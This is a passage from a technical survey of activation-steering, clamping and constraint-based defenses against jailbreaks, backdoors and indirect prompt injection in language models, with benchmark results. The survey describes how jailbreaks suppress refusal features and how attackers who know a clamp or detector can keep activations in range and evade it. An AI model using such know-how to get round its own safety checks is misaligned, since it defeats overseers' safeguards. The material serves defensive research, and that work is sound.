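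CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than a dense difference-in-means vector in all four models, with the widest gap on unfamiliar attacks. CC-Delta also preserved knowledge, instruction following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Results against trained defenses were more mixed. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its activations, was about as safe as CC-Delta in Llama but less useful. It made the other three models safer than CC-Delta could. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to scramble its representations of harmful content, ruined fluency in every model except Llama.

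The dense baseline may have been at some disadvantage. For each permitted loss of usefulness, Assogba and colleagues picked each method's safest configuration. CC-Delta has two settings to vary (strength and number of features), while the dense vector has only strength, so CC-Delta had more chances of a good result. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a wide gap across four models.

The result is often taken as evidence for editing in the sparse feature space, but the finished edit does not need the SAE at all. Each selected feature shifts by a fixed amount, so the decoded change is the same for every token:

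h ← h + α(Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + …)

where the sum runs over the selected features. This is additive steering with one dense vector. Assogba and colleagues derive this themselves and recommend computing the vector in advance, which removes a 13- to 29-fold slowdown of the steering step. So CC-Delta is good evidence that an SAE can help to *find* a steering vector, by filtering out shifts that have little to do with the jailbreak. It says little about clamps, whose edit depends on zᵢ and can't be computed in advance.

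CC-Delta also needed tens to hundreds of features to work well. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier studies, including the one by O'Brien and colleagues and the AXBENCH comparison, found SAE steering weak partly because they used only a few features.

### Suppressing harm and adding refusal

REINS, which Ding and colleagues published in August 2026, uses two sets of features. The first set supports the harmful answer and varies with the prompt. The unedited model generates up to 32 tokens of its answer, and REINS uses gradients to find the features that contributed most to their content. It then restarts the answer with those features set to zero throughout, which is a true cap. The second set comes from 16 examples of refusals and stays fixed. REINS adds to these features rather than capping them, and only at the start of the answer, where the model settles on refusing or complying.

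Ding and colleagues tested REINS on harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as running a film's crowdfunding campaign with laundered money. Without REINS, Qwen3.5-4B-Base gave harmful answers to 90.3% of the requests and refused 3.7%. With REINS, harmful answers fell to 26.3% and refusals rose to 63.7%, while unusable text stayed below 3%. Zeroing only the harmful features mostly produced harmless answers that weren't refusals, and adding only the refusal features left many harmful answers.

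The starting rate is high partly because Ding and colleagues revised the prompts until this same model complied with more of them. The model is also a base model, so it lacks the later training that teaches chat models to refuse. REINS also reduced harmful answers on three existing benchmarks, so its gain is less likely to depend on the new prompts. Its margin over O'Brien and colleagues' method is harder to judge, because the baseline named after that method suppressed features that were more active on harmful prompts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature.

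REINS lowered scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 40.0% to 35.1% when applied to every prompt, and changed 26.4% of the model's answers across two benchmarks. Ding and colleagues therefore added a gate that compares the prompt's features with those of known harmful prompts and applies REINS only when the similarity exceeds a threshold. With the gate, harmful answers stayed at 26.7%, the GPQA score returned to 40.0%, and only 0.1% of the benchmark answers changed. The gate works like CAST's test on the prompt and presumably has the same weakness when a conversation turns harmful later. But any edit that raises refusal features seems to need a similar gate, because these features are normally off on harmless text.

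### Restoring a feature that a jailbreak has suppressed

If a jailbreak works by suppressing a refusal feature, setting a minimum activation for that feature seems like the natural defense. Swain and Dutta tested something close to this in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (October 2026), using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input.

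A feature can be off because the text gives it nothing to respond to, or because other active features push its reading below the threshold even though the text does. Swain and Dutta call the second kind of feature suppressed. They measure the suppression by adding up the contributions of every active feature whose output points against the suppressed feature's encoder vector.

They first looked for features that refusal depends on. Setting a single feature to zero changed as many as 82.5% of refusals to compliance, depending on the feature and the model. They then used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the model complied, and compared each feature's activation before and after the rewriting. In Qwen3-8B, the activation of one important feature fell from 44.1 to 19.9, while the suppression acting on it more than tripled. To test whether suppression could cause compliance, they kept the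 original prompt and multiplied the activations of the suppressing features by eight. The target features' activations fell by 42% on average, and the model complied with 29% of the requests it had refused, compared with 5% when they amplified random features.

Restoring a feature's value rarely restored refusal in Gemma 2 2B, despite the promising evidence for a floor. Swain and Dutta took 182 successful jailbreaks and set one feature back to the value it had on the original, refused prompt. Refusal returned in only 27 (15%). Reducing the suppressing features didn't reliably restore it either.

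The features that refusal needed most were no better at restoring it. Removing one feature broke 82% of refusals, but clamping it restored none of the refusals lost to jailbreaks, while clamping the least critical of the ten features restored 30%. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features together. If refusal required five features to be high and a jailbreak lowered all five, clamping one to a minimum value would leave the other four too low. Removing any one of the five would still break refusal, so an ablation experiment can make a feature appear to control refusal by itself when it is only one of several that are necessary.

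The 15% figure is rough, however, because only three of the ten features had lost activation on the jailbroken prompts. The others had stayed the same or risen, so setting them to their earlier values may have restored nothing. The feature with the best restoration rate had risen from 1.3 to 24.3, so the clamp probably lowered it. Some of the 27 refusals may therefore have occurred because the model was disturbed, regardless of which features were clamped. Repeating the test with random features would show how many. But the three features that had clearly fallen restored refusal in only 10, 20 and 25% of cases, so the main conclusion still holds. Gemma 2 2B is also a base model, which tends to continue text rather than follow instructions, and a chat model might respond differently.

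O'Brien and colleagues did get widespread refusal from one feature, which seems to contradict this, but the size of the edit probably explains the difference. They raised the feature high enough to change most of the model's answers, which also lowered its scores on every benchmark, while Swain and Dutta only returned a feature to its normal level. A floor on a single refusal feature may therefore be too weak to restore refusal when set at a normal value, and setting it high enough to force refusal damages unrelated abilities.

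Setting a minimum activation for a whole group of features might work better, as the results from CC-Delta suggest, but none of these studies tested this. It would require either a gate or very low thresholds, because each feature in the group would further alter the model's activations on harmless tokens.

### When a feature is the better handle

SAE features are most attractive for capping something specific and rare. A cap on a money laundering feature, for example, edits a token only when that feature is active. In contrast, every token has some projection onto a difference-in-means direction, so a cap low enough to affect the behavior may edit many tokens. A cap on one feature can still miss the behavior if the SAE has split it among several features. Features also help when a developer has few examples, since O'Brien and colleagues found their candidate features with a single prompt.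 They are also useful when the available examples differ in irrelevant ways that a selection method like CC-Delta's can filter out.

For broad behaviors, the difference in means is usually the better starting point because it combines the contributions of many features into one direction, as a floor on refusal or on the assistant character requires. Yeo and colleagues treated the dense refusal direction as the upper limit that they tried to approach with their feature sets. The difference in means also takes very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues spent about a week training their SAEs for a small model on one high-end chip, and a developer whose model has no public SAE would have to do something similar.

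Features aren't clearly better than a difference-in-means direction for detection either. Swain and Dutta tried to distinguish harmful prompts that Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B had refused from benign ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on the activations of all active features scored 0.67 for Gemma and 0.42 for Qwen, while projections on a difference-in-means direction scored 0.55 and 0.45. Adding information about what drives and suppresses each of 50 selected features raised the scores to 0.79 and 0.72. An ordinary feature clamp doesn't use that information, because it depends only on whether the feature is active and how strongly.

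## What the interventions cost in capability

Setting one refusal feature to a high value roughly halved a small model's MMLU score. A coding model solved about as many problems with the caps on cheating-related activations as without them, and the floor on the Assistant Axis caused no measured loss on four benchmarks. The studies used different tasks and chose their settings in different ways, so these results don't reliably rank the methods. Comparing them requires a stricter definition of capability loss.

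### Defining the cost

The capability cost of an edit is the drop in a model's score on tasks unrelated to the target behavior, at a stated strength, on questions that nobody used to choose that strength:

cost(s) = score with no edit − score with the edit at strength s

The strength of an intervention, s, is the multiple of the vector when a vector is added, and the threshold together with the choice of layers when activations are clamped. A measured loss of capability means little unless the strength is also given, because any edit is harmless if it is weak enough. The Assistant Axis benchmarks don't meet the last condition.

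Excess refusals, flatter writing and weaker resistance to jailbreaks are also side effects, but should be measured separately from capability. A model may refuse a chemistry question it could answer correctly, or become easier to jailbreak without losing any capability. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) makes a similar distinction, testing whether an edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves behaviors related to the target, and whether those related behaviors survive a change in the kind of prompt. Steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests largely passed the first two tests but consistently failed the last.

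Yang and colleagues average eleven side effects into one score. In two Gemma 2 models, any activation edit they tested that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage on this average.

The experiments did not test clamping. The closest method was PSR, which learns a direction and a gate that sets its strength at each token. On English prompts in the smaller model, a version of PSR that acts at every layer raised the target concept's score by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.07 on a similar scale. A version that acts at one layer raised the concept score by 0.78 and lowered fluency by 0.38. Both versions have the gate, so adjusting the strength for each token is evidently not enough to keep text fluent.

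### How far an added vector can go

The most careful measurement of capability loss is for added vectors. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026), Deepanshu Raj used contrastive activation addition on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (two Llama models, one Mistral and one Qwen). He steered seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, up and down in each model, for 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction.

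For each combination, Raj chose a layer using only data about the behavior. He then tried a range of strengths and measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). A strength qualified only if, on all three benchmarks, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for that change stayed within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of loss. He chose the qualifying strength that changed the behavior most, or zero if no other strength qualified. He then froze the setting and tested it on new questions.

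| Loss allowed | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Kept both the behavior and the budget on new questions | Share of nonzero settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The percentages in the last column leave out the combinations for which no useful strength qualified. Of all 56 combinations, 16% produced a usable edit at the 1-point budget, compared with 71% at 3 points.

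On new questions, the interventions raised the probability of the chosen answer by an average of 0.124, almost the same as the 0.125 on the data used for selection. Under the strictest limit on capability loss, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior, but only 9 stayed within the limit. A developer who measures a clamp's capability loss only on the data used to tune it will therefore probably underestimate the loss, even if the clamp's effect on behavior persists on new data.

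Some of the failures at 1 point are probably due to sampling error rather than lost capability. Suppose an edit does no net harm but changes 5% of answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.05/1500), or about 0.6 points, so the lower end of the confidence interval lies about a point below the measured change. This edit would fail the 1-point test about half the time on each benchmark, but would almost never fail the 3-point test. Raj acknowledges that conservative bounds may explain part of the low survival rate. Showing reliably that an edit lowers accuracy by less than one point would take roughly 5,000 questions per benchmark, several times as many as any of the four benchmarks in the Assistant Axis study had.

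The larger worry is what happened on tests that played no part in choosing the strength. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 drops were clear on their own, but the average is still more than three times the loss that the budget allowed on the other benchmarks. One plausible reason is that the three protected benchmarks only compare given answers, whereas a GSM8K solution takes many steps, and the vector disturbs each of them. (The Assistant Axis study did include GSM8K, which makes its result more reassuring.)

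In free writing, steering in either direction also raised the hallucination score given by a judge model, from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4. In 12 of 288 sets of matched responses, at least one response ran past 4,096 tokens without ending, a problem that a multiple-choice test can't detect.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect damage at high steering strengths. They analyzed a simplified language model and found that as the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, so strengths between those peaks can be useful. At higher strengths, a few tokens get nearly all of the probability. The peaks also depend on the context, so the same strength can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another. A clamp varies its push based on the activation's projection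 onto the clamped direction, but that projection may have little to do with where the peaks lie.

### Why removing a direction can do too little or too much

Directional ablation in its usual form has no strength setting to tune, yet its results vary widely. When Dang and Ngo (2026) removed the refusal direction after the last layer in *Centered Ablation*, Llama 3.2 3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, while Gemma 2 9B broke down into repeating "Here Here Here" on half of its prompts. They traced both failures to the value that ablation sets for the projection onto the refusal direction.

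The last layer is a convenient place to study this because only a normalization and one matrix remain between it and the token scores. The normalization divides the activation by its size, and the matrix is linear. Removing part of v from the activation therefore subtracts a matching part of v's own scores. Up to a positive factor that doesn't change which token comes first, the result is:

new scores = old scores − √d · cos(h, v) · f

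Here d is the number of entries in the activation h, and f lists the score that v alone would give each token in the vocabulary. Because f never changes, the edit always shifts the tokens' scores in the same proportions. Only the cosine depends on the text. Its magnitude sets the size of the shift, and its sign determines which tokens gain and which lose. If the shift varies more across the vocabulary than the model's own scores do, the same few tokens score highest at every step and the text becomes repetitive.

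Ablating a direction v leaves harmless text alone only if harmless activations have a cosine near zero with v. Often they don't, because activations at the last layer cluster around a shared direction, far from the origin, and v usually overlaps with that direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average cosine with v was −0.28 for harmless prompts and 0.32 for harmful ones. Ablation sets both to zero, so it moved the harmful activations only about halfway to the harmless average and pushed the harmless ones nearly as far in the opposite direction. Dang and Ngo were trying to make the model comply with harmful requests. The edit succeeded on only 10% of those requests and changed 44% of the answers to harmless ones.

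Their correction removes the shared part from the direction. If m is a unit vector along the average harmless activation, the new direction is

u = v − (v · m)m

scaled back to length one. Harmless activations now have an average cosine of about zero with u, so zero has become an ordinary value. In the same model, attack success rose to 57% and the share of changed harmless answers fell to 26%. Across eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the correction raised attack success by 29 and 46 points in the two where ablation had done too little. It also cut collapsed answers in Gemma 2 9B from 50% to 1%.

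Another solution is to keep v and change the target value. Marshall and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name affine concept editing. If c is the average projection of harmless activations, the edit is:

h ← h − (p − c)v

Clamping sets every activation's projection p along a chosen direction to a fixed value c, whereas ablation sets it to zero. A cap at c makes the same edit as the clamp when p is above c and no edit when p is below it. A cap with a threshold taken from ordinary text therefore avoids ablation's main mistake of treating zero as normal. Editing the same direction can do too little, work well or ruin the text, depending on the value chosen. With a clamp, the developer at least has to choose that value from data.

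But a clamp could also have a weakness of this second solution. In the models where v overlapped most with the shared direction, setting projections to c changed 39 to 46 percentage points more of the harmless answers than the corrected direction did, because harmless activations vary in how far they extend along the shared direction. Suppose they extend 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and v has a cosine of 0.44 with the shared direction. This alone gives their projections on v a standard deviation of 4.4. A cap could then act on a harmless activation only because it extends unusually far along the shared direction. Removing the shared part of v before setting the threshold might help. This would need its own experiment, because the clamps on character and cheating act well before the last layer, and the formula does not hold that early.

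Dang and Ngo also found that two widely used safety judges score collapsed text in opposite directions, which could produce a 46-point effect where none exists. So they counted an attack as successful only if the answer was fluent, and used a compression program to detect repetition. Studies of safeguards need to check fluency too, because an intervention that reduces a model's output to nonsense also stops it from giving harmful answers.

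### When harmless steering weakens refusal

A model can keep its abilities and still become less safe. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added vectors to six chat models for traits such as openness and self-awareness, none of them chosen for its connection to refusal. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. In an extreme case, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward self-awareness raised harmful answers from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with one.

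In five of the six models, the cosine between the added vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vector changed the success of one attack. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made jailbreaks easier, and in the Qwen models a vector that pointed with it made the model refuse more harmless requests. But removing each vector's component along the refusal direction typically reduced the changes in attack success by only 15 to 25%.

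Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that a vector can weaken refusal without overlapping with it. They added random vectors to models that had refused every harmful request in the test. At a strength that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by less than a point, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time. Vectors from SAE features had about the same effect, even when the features represented harmless things such as lists of options, and the vectors that led to harmful answers had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction. These vectors were large, three quarters as long as a typical activation, so the results may reflect strong disturbances in general more than careful steering. But a developer who checked only MMLU would not have noticed that the vectors weakened refusal.

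Steering a model toward ordinary product goals can have the same effect. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering a model to write in JSON raised the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 20% to 26%, and steering it to be more compliant raised the rate to 34%.

All three studies added vectors, so they don't show directly what a clamp would do. The geometry suggests that it would share the fault on every token it edits. If r is the refusal direction, a clamp that moves the projection on v from p to p′ changes the projection on r by:

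(p′ − p)(r · v)

If the refusal direction r and the clamped direction v have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a cap that lowers the projection on v by 10 also lowers the projection on r by 2. Ordinary text is largely unaffected if the clamp seldom acts on it, but harmful requests may be affected because they could be the inputs that push the projection on v out of range.

The floor on the Assistant Axis halved the harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, so it clearly did not weaken refusal overall against them. But Lu and colleagues tested the clamp at scale only on persona jailbreaks, and the effect of an added vector differs a good deal from one attack to another. With little extra work, any study could also test a clamped model on other common jailbreaks and on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

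If a clamp weakens refusal, the damage may be repairable. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, trained a direction and removed it from a steering vector. The training rewarded refusals of harmful prompts while limiting both false refusals and changes to the vector's intended effect. The table gives the average success rate of attacks across three steered behaviors and seven scenarios, including attacks not used in training.

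| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors still had 88 to 113% of the intended effect on average, and false refusals rose by at most about four points. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits on training in one test, false refusals rose by 50 points.

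A clamp could also use such a vector, measuring the projection p on the original v but moving the activation along the corrected vector w, scaled to length one. To reach the threshold τ exactly, the edit would be ((τ − p)/(v · w))w. This is only 11% longer than the ordinary edit if v and w have a cosine of 0.9, but it becomes very large if they are nearly perpendicular.

### Fiction, role-play and long tasks

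*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a test can reveal a side effect only if it gives the affected behavior a chance to occur. This seriously limits the tests of the clamp on character. IFEval, MMLU Pro, GSM8k and EQ-Bench don't measure how well a model writes stories or keeps a character believable, and these are the abilities that a floor on the Assistant Axis seems most likely to harm.

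There are several indirect reasons to expect some harm. Requests for a particular authorial voice and questions that make the model invent a backstory both lower the projection, so the floor would often act on them. Traits such as "dramatic", "enigmatic" and "subversive" also lie away from the assistant end of the axis. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has had no chat training, the model described itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded. Gemma's base version became less energetic and enthusiastic.

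Clamping that harms role-play might also harm storytelling that involves no role-play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that features separating a model's assistant behavior from its role-playing partly overlap with those separating its assistant behavior from storytelling.

However, the clamped Qwen still agreed to play an information broker, so the clamp does not eliminate role-play. It may only make characters blander, or stop them from doing anything an assistant wouldn't. No published study appears to have measured which of these happens, or how much worse the fiction gets. Lu and colleagues could rerun their 275 role prompts with the clamp on and count how many responses still play the role fully. To measure quality, readers could compare pairs of stories from the clamped and unclamped models without knowing which model wrote which.

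The evidence on emotional conversation is almost as limited. In EQ-Bench, a model rates the feelings of characters in a short dialogue. A model could do this well and still be cold to a distressed user. The replayed conversations are closer to real use, but there were only a few, and nobody has reported how real users respond to the clamped replies. Excessive warmth was part of the problem in those conversations, so a good test would need to distinguish support from flattery.

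For long agent tasks, the best evidence is the solve rate with cheating-related activations capped, in runs of up to 120 turns. That evidence covers only one model and a different activation direction. Lu and colleagues tested no agents, and they switched off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. A coding agent that reads a novelist's manuscript or an angry customer's emails may cross the clamping threshold for reasons unrelated to its own character.

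If the floor does make the model worse at writing fiction, lifting it whenever a user asks for a character could help, but this would also lift it for persona jailbreaks, which begin with the same request.

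## Robustness to adversarial prompting

Lu and colleagues tested their clamp on persona jailbreaks written without knowledge of it. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a clamped model can also try many new prompts and keep whatever works, or study the clamp and look for prompts it doesn't affect.

### Three levels of attack

Tests of a safeguard differ in what they allow the attacker to know and do:

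- With fixed prompts, researchers run existing attacks on the defended model. Nobody changes the prompts in response to the defense.
- With search, a person or program tries prompts on the defended model and uses its answers to choose the next ones. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defense works.
- With full knowledge, the attacker has the model's weights, the directions and the thresholds, and optimizes prompts against the defended model.

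An attacker can realistically have full knowledge of a published clamp. If a company serves an open-weight model with the clamp switched on, an attacker could download the same model, apply the settings that Lu and colleagues released for Qwen and Llama, and look for prompts that get past the clamp before sending any to the company.

Most clamps have been tested only against fixed prompts. The floor on the Assistant Axis roughly halved the success rate of existing persona jailbreaks, but a search found no adaptive tests of it. Meek and colleagues tested their specification prompt against an adversarial instruction, but not their caps. O'Brien and colleagues went further by testing their clamp on the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini against Crescendo, an attack that adjusts to the model's replies.

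Feature clamps have also done well against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), the defender knew neither the trigger nor its intended answer, and chose features that behaved unusually compared with a small set of clean inputs. For one trigger in Gemma 2 9B, clamping those features cut the attack's success from 100% to 1.7%, while accuracy on a news-classification task fell only from 93.0% to 92.2%. In this test, however, the attacker could not choose a new trigger after seeing the defense.

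The closest thing to an adaptive test of the Assistant Axis floor is an experiment on personas that used no clamp. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a model's persona strongly affected how often optimized attacks succeeded. Giving the attack software information about the persona made no further difference, and for 79.6% of requests the software produced identical attack text with and without that information. This is mildly encouraging for a clamp on character, because the model's state while answering mattered more than what the attacker knew about it, but the software may just have made little use of the information.

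### How an attack can stay within the bound

The main objection to relying on a clamp against attackers has five steps:

1. A clamp guarantees only that the projection on v stays in range at the layers where it acts.
2. The model's answer depends on the whole activation, including thousands of dimensions perpendicular to v.
3. Some activations whose projections are in range lead to harmful answers.
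4. Some prompts produce those activations.
5. On such a prompt the clamp makes no edit, so the model answers exactly as it would without the clamp.

In the earlier toy example, the activations (1, 0) and (5, −3) both have a projection of 0.6 on v = (0.6, 0.8). A cap at 1.5 leaves both unchanged, although they are far apart in the direction perpendicular to v. If the second activation leads to a harmful answer, the cap cannot prevent it.

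An attacker may never need to query the clamped model, because any jailbreak of the ordinary model also works on the clamped one if it keeps the projection within the clamp's range at every token and clamped layer. An added vector, by contrast, changes every activation, so an old jailbreak has to work on what is effectively a slightly different model.

Models with the Assistant Axis floor still gave harmful answers to at least a third of the jailbreaks, which is good evidence that such answers can occur while the projection is in range. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that refusal features in the middle layers stay substantially active even when an attack succeeds, so a floor on those features might not change them. This fits Swain and Dutta's finding that restoring a single refusal feature rarely restored refusal.

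It is less certain whether attackers can find prompts that keep the projection in range. They can influence activations only through the prompt, and the words that make a model comply may unavoidably move the projection. For instance, a persona jailbreak might not work unless the model adopts a persona, which may itself push the projection out of range. Only adaptive tests can settle this for a particular clamp.

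### More layers, more directions, better directions

Clamping several layers, as Lu and colleagues did, is one reply to the objection, because a prompt must then keep the projection in range at every layer to avoid being clamped. But if all the bounds concern the same concept, a prompt that satisfies one may satisfy most of the others.

Recent evidence suggests that monitoring one concept at several layers is not enough to detect jailbreaks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., June 2026) tested several detectors against attackers who had full knowledge of them. One detector, HiddenDetect, flags a prompt if its activations resemble a refusal direction at a chosen set of layers. It caught 4% of the attacks on Llama 2 7B and none of those on Vicuna 7B. A floor on the same direction might do better, because prompts evade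 HiddenDetect by having low refusal readings, and a floor raises low readings. However, harmless prompts also have low readings, so the floor would act on them too.

The detector that Zhang and colleagues propose did much better. It records which known prompts a new prompt's activations lie closest to at every layer, and it caught 76% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 85% of those on Vicuna. This suggests that extra layers help more when the defense reads more than one direction at each. (They designed the attack on their own detector themselves, so someone else might find a stronger one.)

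Another reply is to bound many directions. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) gives an example in which this mattered a great deal, using a backdoor in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Removing one shared direction from all the affected modules cut the backdoor's success from 60.4% to 24.2%, while removing a separate direction from each module cut it to zero. The shared direction did less because it barely overlapped with the trigger's effect in each module. If g is the shared direction and u is the main direction of the trigger's effect, removing g removes only about this fraction of the effect's squared size:

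cos²(g, u)

The average cosines were at most 0.139, so at least 98% of the effect remained. The experiment removed directions rather than clamping them, but a cap on the wrong direction would also leave most of the effect in place.

Each extra bound can also alter the model's processing of harmless text. If each of 50 bounds acted independently on 1% of ordinary tokens, together they would affect about 40% of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.4).

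A developer can also test directions causally and keep only those that change the behavior when edited. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) found a direction that cleanly separated attacks on held-out data, but the attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time with the edit and 30.3% without it, so a clamp on that direction would have been useless.

Causal tests are well worth running, but they show only that moving the projection changes the model's behavior on the attacks tested. Ruling out in-range attacks would require showing that no prompt can cause the harmful behavior without moving the projection, which is a much stronger claim.

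### Activation Boundary Defense

A defense can define a whole region that activations must stay inside, rather than choosing a few directions. Gao, Geng and colleagues introduced an early version, Activation Boundary Defense, in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (December 2024). They compared more than 30,000 prompts and concluded that jailbreaks push activations out of the region that harmful requests normally occupy, where the model recognizes harm and refuses.

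Their defense pulls individual numbers in the activation back toward their average. If x is one of these numbers and μ is the average for the layer, the edit is:

x′ = μ + α tanh(β(x − μ))

Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so x′ stays within α of the average. This smoothly clamps individual coordinates from both sides, rather than clamping a learned direction. The limits form a box aligned with the coordinate axes, which have no special meaning in the residual stream. An automated search chose which layers to edit, mainly layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna 7B, and what fraction of the coordinates to edit.

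Gao and colleagues intended the edit to leave normal values almost unchanged, but it does so only when αβ is near 1, because the formula multiplies deviations close to the average by αβ. The search started from α = 1 and β = 0.5, which would halve even the smallest deviations.

The paper's abstract reports an average defense rate of over 98%. In a larger test on Vicuna 7B, with 520 harmful requests, the average was 86.5%. That average includes requests with no jailbreak, which the model nearly always refused even without the defense. The average over the six jailbreaks alone was about 84%. The defense stopped at least 91% of attempts with five of the jailbreaks but only 20.8% with AutoDAN, up from 2.5% without it.

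In these figures, an answer counts as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "Sorry" and "As an", so an answer that began "As an experienced chemist" would count as a success for the defense. General answer quality was about the same with the defense (3.33 out of 5) as without it (3.28). Gao and colleagues report no attack designed specifically against the defense.

### The safety polytope

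Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learned the region's boundaries from examples of safe and unsafe text. Their method, SaP (short for Safety Polytope), requires an activation to satisfy many constraints at once. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a follow-up, gives a compact definition, which in terms of the activation h amounts to:

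φₖ · g(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K

Here g is a small learned network that turns the activation into a longer list of features. Each φₖ is a direction in that feature space, and each ξₖ is a threshold. Each inequality allows a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a polytope is the region where all the half-spaces overlap. If g left activations unchanged and K were 1, this would be an ordinary cap.

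SaP looks for the smallest change to h that satisfies all the constraints, which is no change if h already satisfies them. Solving for all the constraints together also avoids having separate clamps undo each other. In practice, Chen and colleagues approximate the solution with 100 small optimization steps, so an edited activation may still end up slightly outside the region that satisfies the constraints. Their settings for Qwen also reward moving deeper into this region, so the edit may change some activations that were already inside.

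SaP was tested on nine attacks and trained on examples from the three that worked best on each model. The table gives average attack success and accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | With SaP | MMLU, no defense | With SaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

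Nearly all of Qwen's remaining 11.8% attack success rate comes from one attack, which succeeded every time with or without SaP. The other eight averaged below 1% with SaP. The attack that always succeeded is an existing method named "Adaptive Attack", and the paper does not describe adapting it to SaP.

More constraints generally helped, up to about 20 for Llama and 30 for the other two models. Chen and colleagues also tried steering with an ordinary neural classifier instead of half-spaces. Here too, detecting harm accurately did not guarantee steering away from it effectively. In Llama, the classifier told safe text from unsafe more accurately than SaP (97.3% against 91.2%), but it lowered the success rate of one strong attack only from 30% to 27%, while SaP lowered it to 0.4%.

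SaP also made Ministral's answers incoherent under many of the attacks, so some attacks may have failed because the model wrote nonsense. MMLU scores would not reflect this because the benchmark's questions contain no attacks.

Zhang and colleagues included SaP in their full-knowledge tests as a detector that flags any prompt outside the safe region. It caught 73% of ordinary optimized attacks but none of the attacks designed with knowledge of SaP. Of the latter, 62% of those on Llama 2 and 92% of those on Vicuna produced harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the space has so many dimensions that an activation can satisfy every constraint and still have plenty of freedom to vary. The same objection applies to a single clamp, and using dozens of learned constraints did not remove it.

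The result counts against SaP as a safeguard, but it doesn't directly measure SaP's steering. The detector reads the prompt, whereas the steering also acts on each token of the answer. A prompt could stay inside the region while the harmful answer leaves it, which would trigger the steering. Zhang and colleagues also write the constraints as acting directly on the activation, with no learned network g. If they tested that version, it was probably weaker, because leaving out g in Ministral raised the average attack success from 1.7% to 51.5%. Running the same attackers against the full steering method would settle both points.

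### CounterSteer

CounterSteer, which Mark Russinovich of Microsoft published in September 2026, has faced much tougher tests than any of the clamps. It defends against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent will read. CounterSteer is an added vector with no threshold. While the agent reads the result of a tool call, such as the text of an email, the code edits every token of that result at three layers:

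h′ = h − ασv, rescaled to the original length of h

The direction v comes from comparing cases where the model followed an injected instruction with cases where it resisted. σ is the standard deviation of the projections in that data, and α ranges from 5 to 12 depending on the model. The resulting push is far larger than most tokens would get from a cap at the edge of the normal range.

Russinovich tested five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions. "Utility kept" is a model's success on harmless tasks as a share of its usual success.

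| Model | Attack success, no defense | With CounterSteer | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
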